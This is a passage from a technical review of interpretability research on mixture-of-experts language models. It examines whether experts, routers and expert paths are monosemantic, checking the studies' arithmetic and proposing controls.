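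These experiments measured loss or imitation accuracy, not polysemanticity. Probing the neurons in such a series of models would directly test whether narrower experts are easier to interpret. Researchers would also have to choose the load-balancing loss carefully, because *MoE Routing Testbed* found that the best models used their experts less evenly as granularity increased.

So far, the effect of the total number of hidden neurons has stronger direct evidence than that of any of the three routing quantities, because the dense chess experiment varied it separately. Direct support for an effect of expert count comes only from toy autoencoders with two or three features, in which Chaudhari and colleagues added experts while keeping $m$ and $k$ fixed. The direct evidence on active experts comes from the chess models, where scores rose with $k$. There is no comparable test of expert width.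 The claim that a lower $k/E$ makes neurons in language models more monosemantic is based on a correlation across six models.

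## Why one expert receives unrelated inputs

Herbst and colleagues found that one neuron inside an expert often predicts a concept well. Lasy and colleagues argue that expert selection can still be polysemantic even if experts represent their features this cleanly.

### Three ways for mixing to reach the router

The idea that polysemanticity "moves into the router" can mean three things. Lasy and colleagues measured one of them, mixed selection, where the router picks the same expert for several unrelated features.

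Another cause is overlap between the router's weight vectors, the rows of the matrix that scores the experts. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) reports that these vectors are highly correlated in standard routers and nearly orthogonal in a design that derives them from the experts' weights. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) adds a training loss that pushes the router's vectors towards orthogonality, so that similar tokens go to similar experts.

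Overlap between router vectors is poor evidence that an expert receives unrelated inputs. Adding the same vector to every router vector changes all the scores by the same amount, so the router still selects the same experts. For example, two experts with router vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, yet the router chooses between them exactly as it would with (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Experts can also receive unrelated inputs when their router vectors are orthogonal. If one vector is the sum of the directions for French and spices, and another is the sum of those for code and medicine, the two vectors can be orthogonal while each expert receives two unrelated kinds of input.

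The third possibility is that the router separates inputs that neurons would otherwise have to tell apart. A neuron may then look monosemantic only because of which tokens reach its expert. Neither Lasy and colleagues nor Herbst and colleagues tested for this. Mankash and colleagues measured how much the choice of experts reveals about a hidden cause, but not whether neurons' apparent monosemanticity depends on that choice. Researchers could test this by running experts on tokens that the router sent elsewhere and checking whether their neurons still respond to only one concept.

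### Hundreds of features per expert

Lasy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 latents for each layer they studied in OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer. If each latent belongs to one expert, the average is 512 latents per expert. For gpt-oss-20b, with 131,072 latents and 32 experts per layer, the average is 4,096. Researchers choose the size of an SAE, so these numbers don't measure how many features the model really has. But a layer almost certainly has far more features than experts, so different features have to share an expert.

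Counting doesn't show whether the features that share an expert are related. Lasy and colleagues propose two hypotheses about this, using the term "micro-domain" for a narrow category such as anatomy or diseases:

- Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert handles similar micro-domains that together form one coherent domain, such as medicine.
- Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert handles a collection of micro-domains that have little to do with each other.

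The hypotheses differ only when there are more micro-domains than experts. Lasy and colleagues favour superposed specialisation and give two theoretical arguments for it, one about interference and one about load balancing.

### Unrelated features can share neurons cheaply

The interference argument relies on computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more functions than it has neurons. This is harder than storing more features than there are dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* notes that the neurons' nonlinear activation functions add interference that researchers don't fully understand. According to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), a central assumption of the theory is that only a few features are active at once.

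*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a network with 50 neurons trained to compute the ReLU of 100 rarely active features. The network fed each feature into a small set of neurons, called its codeword. It recovered the results with a pseudoinverse, a standard linear readout that minimises squared error.

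In a smaller example, four neurons approximately compute six functions, one for each feature. The neurons can form six different pairs, so each feature can feed its own pair. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are 0, its two neurons output 1. The pseudoinverse then gives readings of 0.67 for the active feature, 0.17 for each of the four features that share one of its neurons, and −0.33 for the feature that uses the other two neurons. If the active feature is −1, all the neurons output 0 and all six readings are 0, which is correct.

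Whether training would favour this arrangement depends on the loss. When the active feature is 1, the squared errors add up to 1/3. A network that gives four features a neuron each and ignores the other two has the same squared error on average. If the loss is the fourth power of the error, sharing neurons gives 0.028 and ignoring two features gives 0.333, because the fourth power penalises large errors heavily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a fourth-power loss for their network, but language models train on a different loss, so this result doesn't show that their experts compute in superposition.

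The approximation gets worse when features that share a neuron are active together. Suppose feature A feeds neurons 1 and 2, and feature B feeds neurons 1 and 3. If A is 1 and B is −1, they cancel out on neuron 1, and the reading for A falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Lasy and colleagues argue that unrelated features rarely occur together, so the router can avoid such errors by grouping them.

But related features can also exclude each other. A single token rarely names two spices, so an expert could handle the names of many spices with little interference and still have one coherent domain. Unrelated features, such as being inside quotation marks and naming a chemical, can occur on the same token. The interference argument therefore supports grouping mutually exclusive features, whether or not they are related.

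The argument also assumes that features share neurons. If every feature in an expert had its own neuron, the features wouldn't interfere in the hidden layer, however the router grouped them. This explanation for mixed selection therefore becomes weaker as expert neurons become cleaner. Sharing can also be partial. When Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute absolute values, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more others with smaller weights. A probe might rate such a neuron as nearly clean even though its features still interfere a little.

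### Load balancing within small batches

The load-balancing loss used to train the router can lead one expert to receive unrelated inputs. Suppose half the training text is code and half is medicine, and a layer has two experts and runs one per token. Sending all code to one expert and all medicine to the other spreads tokens evenly over the whole dataset. But in a batch that contains only code, one expert receives everything, and the load-balancing loss is at its maximum. To lower the loss in every batch, the router has to split code across both experts, and medicine too, so each expert handles both subjects.

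Large training runs divide each batch into micro-batches, which often contain only a few sequences. Most open-source training frameworks calculate the load-balancing loss within each micro-batch. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared this with calculating the loss over the whole batch, using language models with up to 43 billion parameters.

With micro-batch balancing, the router used nearly the same mix of experts for code, mathematics and English literature. It selected no expert for more than 15% of the tokens in any of these domains. With whole-batch balancing, it selected many experts for more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text also shared many of their most-used experts, and almost none of these were among the most-used experts for code.

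Whole-batch balancing also improved predictions. In the smallest model, it reduced average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.167 to 8.038. To test whether the larger number of tokens explained this, Qiu and colleagues balanced over random samples the size of a micro-batch, drawn from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.041, so the improvement came from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens. They didn't report expert specialisation for this control.

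The effects of early balancing were also hard to reverse. In a longer run of 100,000 steps, balancing over micro-batches of two sequences until step 10,000 and over 512 sequences afterward gave a final perplexity of 7.283, compared with 7.199 when balancing over 512 sequences from the start.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a mathematical explanation. They model each token's vector as a part $\mu$ that all tokens in the batch share plus a part that differs between tokens. They show that a router whose load-balancing loss is close to zero must give every expert nearly the same score for $\mu$, so $\mu$ has almost no effect on which experts are selected. In a small batch of medical text, the medical topic is part of $\mu$, so the loss trains the router to ignore it. The proof assumes small router scores and considers only a simplified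 balancing loss. In real training the router also has to help predict text, so it probably ignores the topic only partly.

It isn't clear how strongly this argument applies to the models Lasy and colleagues studied. They give OLMoE's batch size as four million tokens, which would normally cover many topics, and note that gpt-oss's is unreported. The argument would apply to OLMoE only if its developers balanced the experts over much smaller parts of each batch.

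Developers can also encourage specialisation directly. In *EMO* (2026), the router selects a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Together with the results of Qiu and colleagues, this suggests that mixed selection depends partly on how developers train a model and doesn't follow inevitably from having few experts.

### Counting the subjects behind each expert

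Lasy and colleagues tested their hypotheses on the deepest layer they had studied in each model, layer 15 of OLMoE and layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. They first measured how much each SAE latent contributes to the selection of each expert. An expert $i$ runs if its score $s_i(x)$ is higher than $\tau_i(x)$, the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The difference is the routing margin:

$$m_i(x)=s_i(x)-\tau_i(x).$$

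If the score is 2.0 and the threshold is 1.5, the margin is 0.5. A latent that contributes 0.8 to the margin is then decisive, because without it the margin would be −0.3. Lasy and colleagues estimate the contribution of latent $f$ as

$$c_{if}(x)=z_f\,d_f\cdot\nabla_x m_i(x),$$

where $z_f$ is the latent's activation, $d_f$ is its direction and the gradient $\nabla_x m_i$ shows how the margin changes with the input. They set negative contributions to zero and subtract the average over tokens that don't reach the expert from the average over tokens that do. A high score means that the latent supports the expert's selection mainly on the tokens that the expert receives.

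The rest of the test has four steps:

1. Assign each latent to at most one expert, with preference for the highest score, and keep the top 20 for each expert.
2. Have a language model describe each latent from the texts that activate it most.
3. Convert the descriptions to vectors with a sentence-embedding model and group them into about 50 clusters.
4. Count how many clusters each expert's 20 latents fall into.

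Each expert's latents fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues expect 1 cluster under domain specialisation and a number approaching 20 under superposed specialisation. If 20 latents were assigned at random to 50 equally large clusters, they would fall into $50(1-0.98^{20})$, or 16.6, clusters on average. An expert's latents are therefore more closely related than a random selection, but they cover many subjects.

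Individual experts also seem to respond to unrelated inputs. One responds to C/C++ preprocessor directives as well as to spices and herbs, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components. Lasy and colleagues also picked an expert at random from layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Its roles include handling words for injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and components such as diodes and resistors.

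Some of these roles may have more in common than they appear to. The injury tokens include "bruis", "abras" and "haemat", which are the beginnings of longer words, and the brand-name tokens are the ends of names. The expert could be partly processing words that the tokenizer has split. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may group tokens that need similar processing, even if their meanings differ, but they didn't test this.

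In a separate check of gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues used about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a text collection that includes scientific papers, legal documents and code. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from each part by that part's share of the whole sample. A ratio of 1 means no preference. An expert with an average workload receives one-eighth of all tokens, so its ratio can be at most 8. Most ratios were close to 1, although some experts strongly preferred code or scientific papers. This is evidence against experts being dedicated to one of these sources, but they could still be dedicated to something that occurs in all of them, such as a grammatical role.

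Other researchers have found experts that the router selects more often for a particular language, or small groups of experts whose removal changes whether a model refuses harmful requests. Lasy and colleagues point out that such findings show something an expert takes part in, but the expert may do many other things. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) also conclude in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that individual experts are polysemantic, although they find clearer meanings in the sequences of experts that tokens pass through.

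### How far the cluster count supports mixed selection

The prediction of exactly one cluster is too strict. The domain specialisation hypothesis allows an expert to handle several related micro-domains, and with 50 clusters for all kinds of text, anatomy and diseases could easily fall into different ones. An expert with five neighbouring medical clusters gets the same count as one with five unrelated clusters. For gpt-oss-20b, an average of 1 may be impossible. If Lasy and colleagues clustered only the selected latents, each of the roughly 50 clusters contained latents from at least one of the 32 experts, so the average was at least about 1.6 clusters per expert.

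Very different experts can also have the same count. An expert whose 20 latents were drawn evenly at random from 14 of the 50 clusters would occupy 10.8 clusters on average, and so would an expert with nine latents in one cluster and the other eleven scattered at random across all 50. Only the second has a clear main subject, along with some unrelated roles. Reporting the share of latents in each expert's largest cluster would distinguish the two. Weighting latents by score would also help, because the twentieth may hardly affect the selection.

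Assigning each latent to only one expert could make experts look more mixed than they are. OLMoE runs eight experts per token and gpt-oss-20b runs four, so one latent can support several experts at once. Suppose 40 medical latents all support the same four medical experts. If experts could share latents, each expert's top 20 could be entirely medical. Under the one-expert rule, each expert gets only ten of them, and if its other ten latents are scattered at random, its top 20 spans about 10 clusters. The rule could also make experts look less mixed, because it stops general-purpose latents from appearing in many experts' lists. Repeating the test without the rule would show which effect is larger.

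The random baseline may understate the case for superposed specialisation because it assumes equally large clusters, which the k-means clustering used here doesn't guarantee. If five large clusters contained half the latents and 45 small ones contained the rest, a random selection of 20 latents would fall into 13.4 clusters on average, much closer to the observed counts. Shuffling the actual latents among the experts would give a better baseline.

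The baseline also changes with the number of clusters, from 8.8 with 10 clusters to 19.1 with 200. Lasy and colleagues chose about 50 using a standard measure of how well separated the clusters are. A count of 11 is hard to interpret without knowing the number of clusters, and a convincing result should hold for coarser and finer groupings.

The quality of the SAEs also matters. In OLMoE, the SAE for layer 15 leaves 22% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 0.7% for layer 3, so the test used the least accurate of the four SAEs for that model. An important latent could be missing or badly described, and an unrelated one could take its place in the top 20. The gpt-oss result is better supported, because its SAEs for layer 20 leave 12 to 15% of the variance unexplained and their latents predict routing better than those of any other layer that Lasy and colleagues tested.

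Late layers may still be a poor choice for this test. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Its late layers used nearly identical experts for both while the model processed the inputs, and began to use different ones once it was generating its answer. The researchers suspect that these layers represent the coming output more than the meaning of the input. The effect was weaker without chat formatting, so it may be small on ordinary text such as the Pile. Running the cluster test on middle layers too would show whether the mixture is specific to late ones.

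Even with these problems, an average of about 11 clusters is hard to reconcile with each expert having one narrow subject. But experts with a main subject and several unrelated side roles could produce the same average, so it doesn't establish the strongest form of superposed specialisation.

### Clean neurons in an expert with several roles

An expert can process unrelated inputs without having any polysemantic neurons. Suppose the directions for "injury" and "electronic component" are at right angles, and the router's vector for an expert is their sum. A token with either feature gives the expert a high score. Inside the expert, one neuron could respond only to the injury direction and another only to the component direction, so neither would be polysemantic.

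The table compares this with two other arrangements of the same features.

| Arrangement | Reasons for selecting the expert | Neuron's meanings on tokens the expert receives | Neuron's meanings on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons in one expert | Two | One | One |
| One neuron for both, but the router sends the expert only injuries | One | One | Two |
| One neuron for both, and the router sends the expert both | Two | Two | Two |

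Herbst and colleagues tested each neuron only on the tokens that its expert received, so their probes can't distinguish the first two arrangements. The cluster test can distinguish them because it examines the reasons for selection. The combination of clean neurons and mixed selection best fits the first arrangement.

However, the two studies examined different sets of experts. Herbst and colleagues searched every layer for the expert with the best neuron for each concept, while Lasy and colleagues averaged over all the experts in one layer. The experts with the cleanest neurons might also have the fewest roles. Both studies included OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, so researchers could check this by running the cluster test on the experts that did best in the probes.

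## What the router reads and what sequences of experts encode

If one expert handles both injuries and electronic components, knowing that a token went to that expert doesn't reveal what the token means. Ye and colleagues argue that the sequence of experts that process a token across layers is much more informative. They begin by separating the information that can affect a router from the information that can't.

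### Splitting the hidden state

Router scores are a linear function of the layer's input vector, or hidden state $h$, so they depend only on the part of $h$ that lies in the space spanned by the rows of the router matrix $W_r$. Ye and colleagues find that space with a singular value decomposition, $W_r=U\Sigma V^\top$, and split the hidden state into two perpendicular parts:

$$h^{\text{vis}}=VV^\top h,\qquad h^{\text{inv}}=h-h^{\text{vis}},\qquad W_r h^{\text{inv}}=0.$$

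The visible part determines all the scores. The invisible part can't change any of them, although the selected experts still process it.

Suppose a layer has two experts with router rows (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and the hidden state is (3, 1, 5). The scores are 7 and 5, so expert 1 runs. The visible part is (3, 1, 0) and the invisible part is (0, 0, 5). Replacing the 5 with any other number leaves both scores the same.

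Some of the visible part also has no effect on which expert runs. In the example, the visible part is the sum of (1, −1, 0) and (2, 2, 0), and (2, 2, 0) adds the same amount, 6, to both scores. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) remove this component by subtracting the average router row from every row in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. In the example, this leaves the rows (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), so only the direction (1, −1, 0) affects which expert runs. With $E$ experts, at most $E-1$ directions can change the selection.

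The difference is only one direction, but it may matter. Because of the load-balancing effect that Wang and colleagues described, this direction can carry activation shared by all tokens in a batch. That activation counts as visible but does not affect the choice of expert.

### What the two parts predict

Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, using about two million tokens of web text. They trained probes to predict the highest-scoring expert in the current layer and the next.

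| Part of the hidden state | Accuracy for the current layer | Accuracy for the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | About 99% | About 35% |
| Invisible | About 67% | About 65–75% |

The 99% accuracy is nearly guaranteed, because a probe on the visible part can copy the router. The 67% is more surprising, since the invisible part has no influence on the current choice. The two parts must be correlated, as they would be if French text affected both. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the information the probe uses causes the routing.

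The 35% accuracy is far better than random guessing, which would be right about 1 to 3% of the time because these models have 32 to 128 experts per layer. So the visible part contains some information about the next layer's choice, though the researchers describe it as containing "almost no information."

They also conclude that experts turn the invisible part into the next layer's routing signal. The probes don't establish this, because the residual stream carries the whole hidden state forward even if the experts add nothing. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a vector in one 64-dimensional subspace has on average only 3% of its squared length in another, unrelated one, so nearly everything the next router responds to could already be present in the current invisible part. Removing the experts' output and checking how often the next router changes its choice would measure the experts' contribution.

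In all six models, the invisible part contained more information than the visible part about a token's language, identity and position, which people might expect to drive routing. The gap was widest in the middle layers. But the visible part is much smaller, with at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3. A random subspace of the same size would be a useful control, because it might also contain much less of this information than the rest of the hidden state.

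### A few large coordinates

Routers also put the most weight on coordinates of the hidden state that have large values. The correlation between a coordinate's average size and the average size of its router weights was about 0.6. Ye and colleagues trained probes on only the largest 2% of coordinates. The probes predicted the top expert with 38 to 78% accuracy, except in some layers of GLM-4.5-Air, where accuracy was 31%. Random sets of coordinates gave 1 to 4%. In OLMoE, about 40 coordinates were enough to pick the right expert out of 64 roughly half the time.

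The researchers call these coordinates "causally sufficient", but a probe learns its own weights and could be using correlations that the router does not use. A direct test would be to set the other 98% of coordinates to zero and run the original router.

The result also covers only the top expert, while these models run four to eight per token. To test how much the other choices depend on weaker signals, Wang and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation in the hidden states. When they kept 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the top expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The first choice may depend on a few strong signals, while many weak ones determine the rest.

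### Whether the routing signal changes between layers

Ye and colleagues say that the routing signal "rotates" from layer to layer. The invisible parts of adjacent layers had cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.90, while the visible parts were much less alike. But this pattern would appear even if the hidden state never changed. Suppose it has ten equal coordinates, and each router reads a different one. The visible parts of two adjacent layers then have a cosine of 0. The invisible parts share eight of their nine coordinates, so their cosine is 0.89.

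Labzin and colleagues tested whether the routing signals in different layers have more in common than this comparison suggests. They expressed each layer's signal in its own coordinates, then rotated those coordinates so that the signals for the same token matched as closely as possible across layers. They then fitted a single linear map to predict each layer's signal from the previous layer's. Across four models, the map explained 39 to 71% of the variance, compared with 3 to 22% without the rotation. Fitting a separate map for every pair of adjacent layers raised this only to 49 to 79%. Shuffling the tokens before the alignment removed nearly all of the improvement from rotation, so the alignment procedure alone did not produce it.

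The predicted signals also worked for routing in layers 9 to 13 of a Granite model, where they raised the loss by 0.007, compared with 0.112 when the researchers skipped the alignment. The signals that drive routing in one layer are therefore still relevant in the next. But averaging or sharing the trained router weights across layers greatly reduced model quality, so the layers aren't interchangeable.

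Some of this predictability comes from the hidden state as a whole changing slowly. Labzin and colleagues compared the routing signals with an equal number of the hidden state's main directions and found that the next layer's values along those directions were easier to predict. But those directions recovered only 41 to 80% of the selected experts, while the routing signals recovered about 99%.

### Routing by similarity

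Wang and colleagues explain expert specialisation through the geometry of hidden states. Their argument starts from the fact that the difference between two tokens' scores is the router matrix times the difference between their hidden states. They let $\Pi$ project onto the main directions of the hidden states and split the difference into the part along those directions and the remainder. The triangle inequality then gives

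$$\lVert W_rh_i-W_rh_j\rVert\le\lVert W_r\Pi\rVert\,\lVert\Pi(h_i-h_j)\rVert+\lVert W_r(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\rVert.$$

If most of the variation lies along the main directions, the last term is small, so tokens with similar hidden states must have similar scores.

The researchers compared all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in the middle layers of five models. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too. The researchers also compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical texts and found that texts with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts.

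Wang and colleagues call similarity between hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert usage. The bound supports only sufficiency, and the triangle contradicts necessity. Hidden states can be far apart and still have the same scores if they differ only in the part invisible to the router, as (3, 1, 5) and (3, 1, −5) do in the two-expert example.

Similar scores can also lead to different experts when the choice is close. Labzin and colleagues show that the selection is certain to stay the same only if every score changes by less than half the gap between the last selected expert and the first rejected one. If those two experts score 7 and 5, each score can change by just under 1 without affecting the selection. If they score 7 and 6.9, a change of 0.06 in each could reverse the choice.

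Routing by geometry can also sort texts by subject. If medical texts have similar hidden states, a router that groups similar states will send them to similar experts. But the geometric account implies that expert usage is no easier to interpret than the hidden states behind it.

Wang and colleagues describe several cases where expert usage doesn't obviously follow the subject. In one, they took solutions that 60 reasoning models wrote to 30 competition mathematics problems and measured which experts three routed models used to process them. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of these experts, and solutions to different problems by the same model shared about as many. The style of the model that wrote a solution may therefore affect expert usage as much as the problem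 does.

In another experiment, researchers gave a model pairs of related prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain or mathematical language. Expert usage was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. While it generated the answers, usage stayed similar for some pairs but diverged sharply for others. Describing an expert from prompts alone may therefore miss much of what it does during generation.

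### Expert paths

Ye and colleagues define a token's expert path as the sequence of highest-scoring experts it visits over consecutive layers. Their main illustration uses 500 occurrences of the colon token in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some belong to type annotations in code, some introduce a list or explanation, and some separate hours from minutes. The three uses follow visibly different paths through the model's 48 layers.

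The colons differ in their surroundings as well as their function. Type annotations occur only in code, so their paths could reflect that the text is code. Comparing them with other colons in code, such as those in dictionaries, would help separate the effect of function from that of surroundings.

There is more systematic evidence that routing depends on context. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compares pairs of sentences containing the same word. In every model tested, the word activated more of the same experts when it had the same meaning in both sentences than when it had different meanings. The difference was larger in the middle layers.

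Ye and colleagues also collected paths for about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens in gpt-oss-20b, using layers 8 to 16, where the visible part contains the least information about language and token identity. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings. One path contained words for "overseas", another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. They conclude that paths are monosemantic even though single experts are not, which fits the mixed results of the cluster test on single experts.

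A path records only one of the four or eight experts that these models run in each layer, so two tokens with the same path could differ in the other experts they pass through.

### Small groups and coherent meanings

Nine layers with 32 experts each allow $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, paths. If ten million tokens were spread evenly and independently over these paths, we would expect only one or two pairs of tokens to share a path. The many groups that Ye and colleagues found show that routing is far from random. But any division of the hidden states into so many small regions would tend to group very similar tokens, whether or not routing has a special role.

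For example, 45 random yes/no tests could create the same number of regions, since $2^{45}=32^9$. Suppose each test checks which side of a randomly oriented plane through the origin a hidden state is on. Two states 5 degrees apart have a 28% chance of agreeing on all 45 tests. At 60 degrees, the chance is about one in 84 million. The resulting groups would contain very similar states, and probably related tokens, even though no single test meant anything.

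In each of the nine layers, Ye and colleagues separately sorted the visible parts, the invisible parts and the full hidden states into 32 clusters each. For each of the three, they grouped tokens that shared a cluster in every layer and sampled 100 groups. An automated rater judged at least 95% of the groups of each kind interpretable, so coherent meaning is not unique to the visible part.

The groups did differ in how many distinct tokens they contained.

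| Representation used for grouping | Distinct tokens among ten samples |
|---|---|
| Visible part | 4.3 |
| Full hidden state | 1.4 |
| Invisible part | 1.1 |

Groups based on the invisible part were coherent mostly because they repeated the same token, so groups based on the visible part must be coherent at least partly for some other reason. This is the study's best evidence that routing signals capture something more general than word identity.

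Some of the diversity may be superficial. Tokenizers often treat "exhibition", "Exhibition" and "exhibition" with a leading space as different tokens, so a group could contain several distinct tokens but only one word. Larger groups can also contain more distinct tokens, so a fair comparison would match group sizes. A group of unrelated tokens would have the highest diversity, so the count is only useful alongside a reliable judgement of coherence.

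The comparison also can't show that the visible part is special among small subspaces. Repeating it with random 32-dimensional subspaces, and with the 32 main directions of the hidden state, would test whether reducing the number of dimensions is enough to produce diverse groups.

### How much paths reveal about the token itself

Routing decisions also preserve a lot of information about token identity. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to reconstruct text from the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected. They recorded which four experts it selected in each of the 24 layers, but not their order, and trained a small network to predict the token. The network identified the correct token 63.1% of the time, from a vocabulary of 201,088. A larger network, given the expert selections for 32 consecutive tokens, recovered 91.2% of the tokens,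 partly because it could use context.

Identifying one of 201,088 tokens takes at most 17.6 bits. A choice of four experts from 32 provides up to 15.1 bits per layer, so the choices across all layers have more than enough capacity to identify a token, although a single layer's choice can't distinguish every token. Recording only the top expert at each of nine layers provides up to 45 bits.

This result doesn't directly contradict the finding about middle layers, because Nuriyev and Kulp used every layer and every selected expert. Most of the information about identity could come from the early layers. Training Nuriyev and Kulp's network on only the top experts in layers 8 to 16 would show how much of this information is in the paths that Ye and colleagues studied.

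Token identity could also explain an earlier result about grammar. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, used top-expert paths to predict whether tokens were nouns, verbs or other parts of speech. Accuracy ranged from 72 to 88% across six models, below the 91% achieved by choosing the most common part of speech for each word. The same word could also appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned paths for particular words. The paths contain grammatical information, but they may not represent grammar separately from the words themselves.

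### Models with fewer paths

In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) studied the paths tokens take through whole models, then built a design that limits those paths. Their ordinary routed model has 24 layers with 16 experts each, which allows about $10^{29}$ paths. They report that tokens cluster into a small fraction of these, with separate paths for punctuation, people's names and verbs such as "said". However, their sample contained only 7.18 million tokens, so it could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible paths.

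Paths rarely repeat in the sample. The ordinary model used 6.26 million different paths for those 7.18 million tokens, so at least 5.35 million paths occurred only once. This means at least 74% of tokens had a path that no other token followed. A path with one token is trivially monosemantic, but a researcher can't generalise from it. The named categories come from frequent paths, which are not typical.

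Gu and colleagues' constrained design, PathMoE, shares router weights within each block of four layers. Hidden states change gradually, so neighbouring layers in a block tend to make corresponding choices. After matching up the expert numbers, they found that adjacent layers agreed on 85.6% of tokens, compared with 62% in the ordinary model. The number of distinct paths fell to 5.11 million, so as few as 42% of tokens may have had a unique path.

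The constraint lowered perplexity from 12.91 to 12.29 and raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 47.5% to 49.6%. In larger models with 16 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by about two percentage points. A model can therefore perform well even when neighbouring routers largely repeat each other.

The experts in PathMoE also seem more interchangeable. When Gu and colleagues randomly permuted the experts in every layer, perplexity rose by 237%, compared with about 5,300% in the ordinary model. If swapping experts matters less, a token's path may reveal less about how the model processed it, even if the tokens that share that path have a clear common meaning.

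In another experiment, Gu and colleagues trained PathMoE for 5,000 steps, found its most frequent paths, and allowed only those for the rest of training. Average accuracy was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, compared with 48.7% without a limit. At least on these benchmarks, the model didn't need millions of finely divided paths.

People could examine 500 paths one by one. Each path would handle one in 500 tokens on average, so it could represent a broad category, such as people's names, or a mixture of unrelated uses. Reading the tokens on all 500 paths would be a much stricter test of whether paths are monosemantic than reading small groups drawn from 35 trillion possible paths.

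## Measuring whether an expert has a single meaning

To say that a path or an expert has one meaning, researchers need a way to judge the tokens it receives. If the router sends every use of "bank", and nothing else, to one expert, that expert receives a single token but handles both the banks of rivers and the banks that lend money. An expert that receives "loan", "deposit" and only the financial uses of "bank" has one subject but several tokens. Lexical specialisation is a preference for particular tokens, whatever they mean in context. Researchers who only count tokens can mistake it for a single meaning.

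### Routing by token

Early studies of open MoE models found little sign of routing by subject. *OpenMoE* (2024) reported that a given token went to only a few experts even in very different contexts, which it called "Context-independent Specialization". *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) found that scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers used nearly the same mix of experts at every layer. It also found that in higher layers, consecutive tokens went to the same expert more often than chance. Token identity alone can't easily explain this, because neighbouring tokens usually differ.

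Lasy and colleagues measured how well token identity predicts routing in newer models. They recorded which experts each token most often went to, then predicted those experts when the token appeared in new text. The F1 score was 0.564 in layer 11 of OLMoE, but only 0.296 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Both models run an eighth of their experts on each token, so predicting "selected" every time would score 0.22. Token identity is therefore a fair guide to routing in the OLMoE layer but a poor one in the gpt-oss layer. Its highest score in gpt-oss-20b was 0.472, in layer 4. Probes that read SAE latents scored 0.740 in the OLMoE layer and 0.730 in the gpt-oss layer 12, which suggests that context influences the router in both models.

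A more direct test keeps the token the same and changes its meaning. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared the experts that a model selected for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The model has about 80 million parameters and 1,024 single-neuron experts per layer. Each layer can route a token several times in a row, choosing four experts each time.

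The two contexts shared one of their four experts at the first and second routing steps, an overlap of 14.3% (one of the seven distinct experts used in either context). At the third step they shared two, an overlap of 33.3% (two of six).

This test uses one word in one pair of contexts and doesn't compare two uses of the same sense. "Muddy river bank" and "steep river bank" might also share only one or two experts, because the surrounding words differ. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* made that comparison in larger models and is better evidence that meaning affects routing.

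### How a language model labels an expert

Herbst and colleagues went beyond token counts and asked a language model to describe what each expert does. To choose the passages it would read, they scored each passage $s$ by the expert's largest contribution to the residual stream:

$$\text{score}(s,i)=\max_{x\in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert f_i(x)\rVert.$$

The routing weight $g_i$ alone would be misleading, because a selected expert can still output a vector close to zero.

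The researchers took one 32-token passage from each document until they had two million tokens, or about 62,500 passages, and kept the 40 highest-scoring passages for each expert. They gave the language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 20 of these passages and the three tokens that the expert most strongly promoted at its peaks. They found these tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the unembedding matrix. This matrix converts the final vectors of the expert's model into scores for the next token. Gemini then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words for the expert.

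Herbst and colleagues tested the label by having the same language model judge ten more of the expert's top passages and ten top passages from other experts in the same layer. They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE and three of Qwen3. Most experts had an F1 above 0.8, and Qwen3's experts often exceeded 0.9.

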